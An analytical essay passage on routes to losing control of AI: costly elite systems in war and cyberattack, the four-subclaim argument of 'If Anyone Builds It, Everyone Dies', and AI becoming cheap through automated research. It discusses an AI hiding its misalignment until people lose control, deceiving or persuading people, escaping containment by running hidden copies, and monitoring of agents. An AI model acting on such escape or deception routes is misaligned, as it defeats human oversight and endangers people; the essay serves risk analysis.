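Doubts about the price of AI labour barely weaken the case for this route to loss of control, because a few rich companies can pay for the research even if it is expensive. Doubts about capability weaken it only if they apply to AI research as well as to other work. AI's inability to repair a boiler is a minor obstacle. An inability to learn without huge amounts of data would be more serious, but if research could overcome that limitation, it would delay this route rather than rule it out.

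### A few systems worth almost any price

Some buyers care much less about price than employers do. A system that cost $10,000 an hour would be too expensive for an accountancy firm, but running it for a year would cost about $88 million, roughly the price of a modern fighter jet. A government might pay this for a system that planned military operations better than its generals, and a drug company might pay it for one important discovery. Carlsmith's first premise, unlike the cost premise, allows for such systems.

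Cybersecurity is an early example of a dangerous skill that companies sell to only a few customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. It also reports that the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. An intelligence agency might pay a great deal for even a few of these flaws.

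Restricting one model may not keep the skill rare, though. In October 2026, a team at Epoch AI that included Yafah Edelman reported that another model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Epoch AI also found that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 launched, though this does not rule out more attacks on companies or governments.

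A few AI systems could cause a disaster. The accidental war that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would need only one automated system on each side, even if AI had replaced hardly any workers. One government or company might also use its system to dominate everyone else, in which case most people would lose control, though humanity as a whole would not. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if AI progress accelerated.

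One objection is that a few AI systems in data centres can do little physically. People would still run the factories, drive the lorries and guard the weapons, and they could refuse to cooperate. Robots do not yet change this much. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but that still means one failure in 25, in a factory that people maintain. An AI system can do more through computer networks, such as shutting down a power station, but it would need people to restart the station.

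Expensive systems should also be easier to supervise. If a system costs $10,000 an hour, paying ten people $100 an hour each to watch it adds only 10% to the cost. Cheap systems are too numerous to supervise this way. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at a time on its main internal platform. Its offline monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of the most serious cases.

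These safeguards are weaker in war, where an army may not be able to wait for ten people to agree, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what a system is allowed to do. A government that fears defeat might also ignore its own experts' warnings.

High prices would lower this risk somewhat by limiting the number of systems, but would not remove it as long as rich governments could pay. Evidence that AI can't do most jobs would make little difference unless it also showed that AI was bad at weapons research, hacking or military planning. However, losing control this way seems more likely to end in war or domination than in extinction, because AI that had not replaced most workers would probably not meet the self-sufficiency condition.

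### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that one sufficiently intelligent system would be enough. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, give a simplified version of the argument. Its main claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, it will cause a civilisational catastrophe. They divide this into four subclaims, all of which have to be true:

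1. Reachable: current techniques can produce superintelligence, because ability grows with compute and data and no barrier stands in the way.
2. Unaligned: developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces, most goals give a system reasons to seek power, and a system that is merely indifferent to people could still kill them.
3. Overpowers: the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and escapes attempts to contain it.
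4. Irreversible: the system hides its misalignment until people have lost control, and they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

None of these subclaims mentions wages or the price of labour. The system could cost billions of dollars and never do an ordinary job.

The conditional in the book's title is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, so it also doesn't depend on the claim that superintelligence is reachable. Suppose someone gives this subclaim a 50% chance and each of the other three 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true. They should then put the chance of catastrophe *if* somebody builds superintelligence at about 51%, and the chance that all four subclaims are true at about 26%.

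The evidence for the subclaims varies widely in quality. Rising test scores support the first, though past growth does not rule out a future barrier. For the second, Barrett and colleagues cite experiments with simple agents, including some in the video game CoinRun. Agents learned the game on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, so they had learned a different goal from the intended one. Researchers disagree about whether this result applies to language models. The claim that a superintelligence would overpower people relies mostly on theory and analogy, because no such system exists.

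Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could completely dismiss all the serious objections to the argument. They also point out that it ignores catastrophes involving weaker AI, such as those that malicious people might cause, and assumes that training methods stay as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to ban superintelligence. This further requires that a treaty is the best remedy and that countries need to adopt it now, two claims that Barrett and colleagues say the book defends far less fully.

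The claim of irreversibility seems too strong if it means people will get no warning. AI agents misbehaved openly in 2026, and OpenAI shelved a model partly for that reason. But a superintelligence could hide things that weaker systems may fail to hide. Warnings also help only if developers respond by fixing the cause instead of the visible behaviour.

Even a superintelligence would need people to do its physical work, at least at first. It would have to pay, persuade or deceive them, and each attempt might expose it. It would also need experiments to learn facts it could not deduce. These obstacles make a takeover within days hard to believe, but they are a weaker objection to a takeover by a system that behaves well for ten years while companies build robots and give it more responsibility.

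The amount of hardware the system needs affects whether people could contain it. If it needed 100,000 chips working together, it could run in only a few places, and people could cut the power to all of them. If it could run on a single chip, it might hide thousands of copies. A large hardware requirement would therefore lower the risk from this route as well as delay it, unless the system found a way to run on fewer chips.

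Doubts about capability matter more for this route than for the others, because a superintelligence has to be better than people at many difficult things at once. Someone who thinks AI will never plan or persuade as well as people has good reason to consider this route very unlikely. Doubting only that robots will improve soon is a weaker reason, since a superintelligence might control people before it could replace them.

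### When research makes AI cheap

High costs may also be temporary, and automated research could bring them down sooner. If AI costs 100 times as much as a person, a tenfold annual fall in price would close the gap in two years. If automated research doubled that pace, to a hundredfold fall a year, the gap would close in one year, except for costs that fall more slowly, such as human checking. A company that at first used AI only for its own research could therefore make it cheap enough for everyone else to use.

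The economic premises would then become true later, and people might have less time to adapt than if AI had spread gradually. Employers could go from finding AI too expensive to finding it cheaper than their staff within a few years. AI systems would also develop much of the new technology, so the people deciding whether to rely on it might understand it less well.

The labour market might give little warning of such a change. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic relied partly on models the company had not released, and thezvi notes that the public models alone could still be read as showing one jump and no other change in pace. If companies keep their best systems for research, wages and employment could look normal while AI was improving quickly. Low replacement today is therefore better evidence about the systems employers can buy than about those AI companies use internally.
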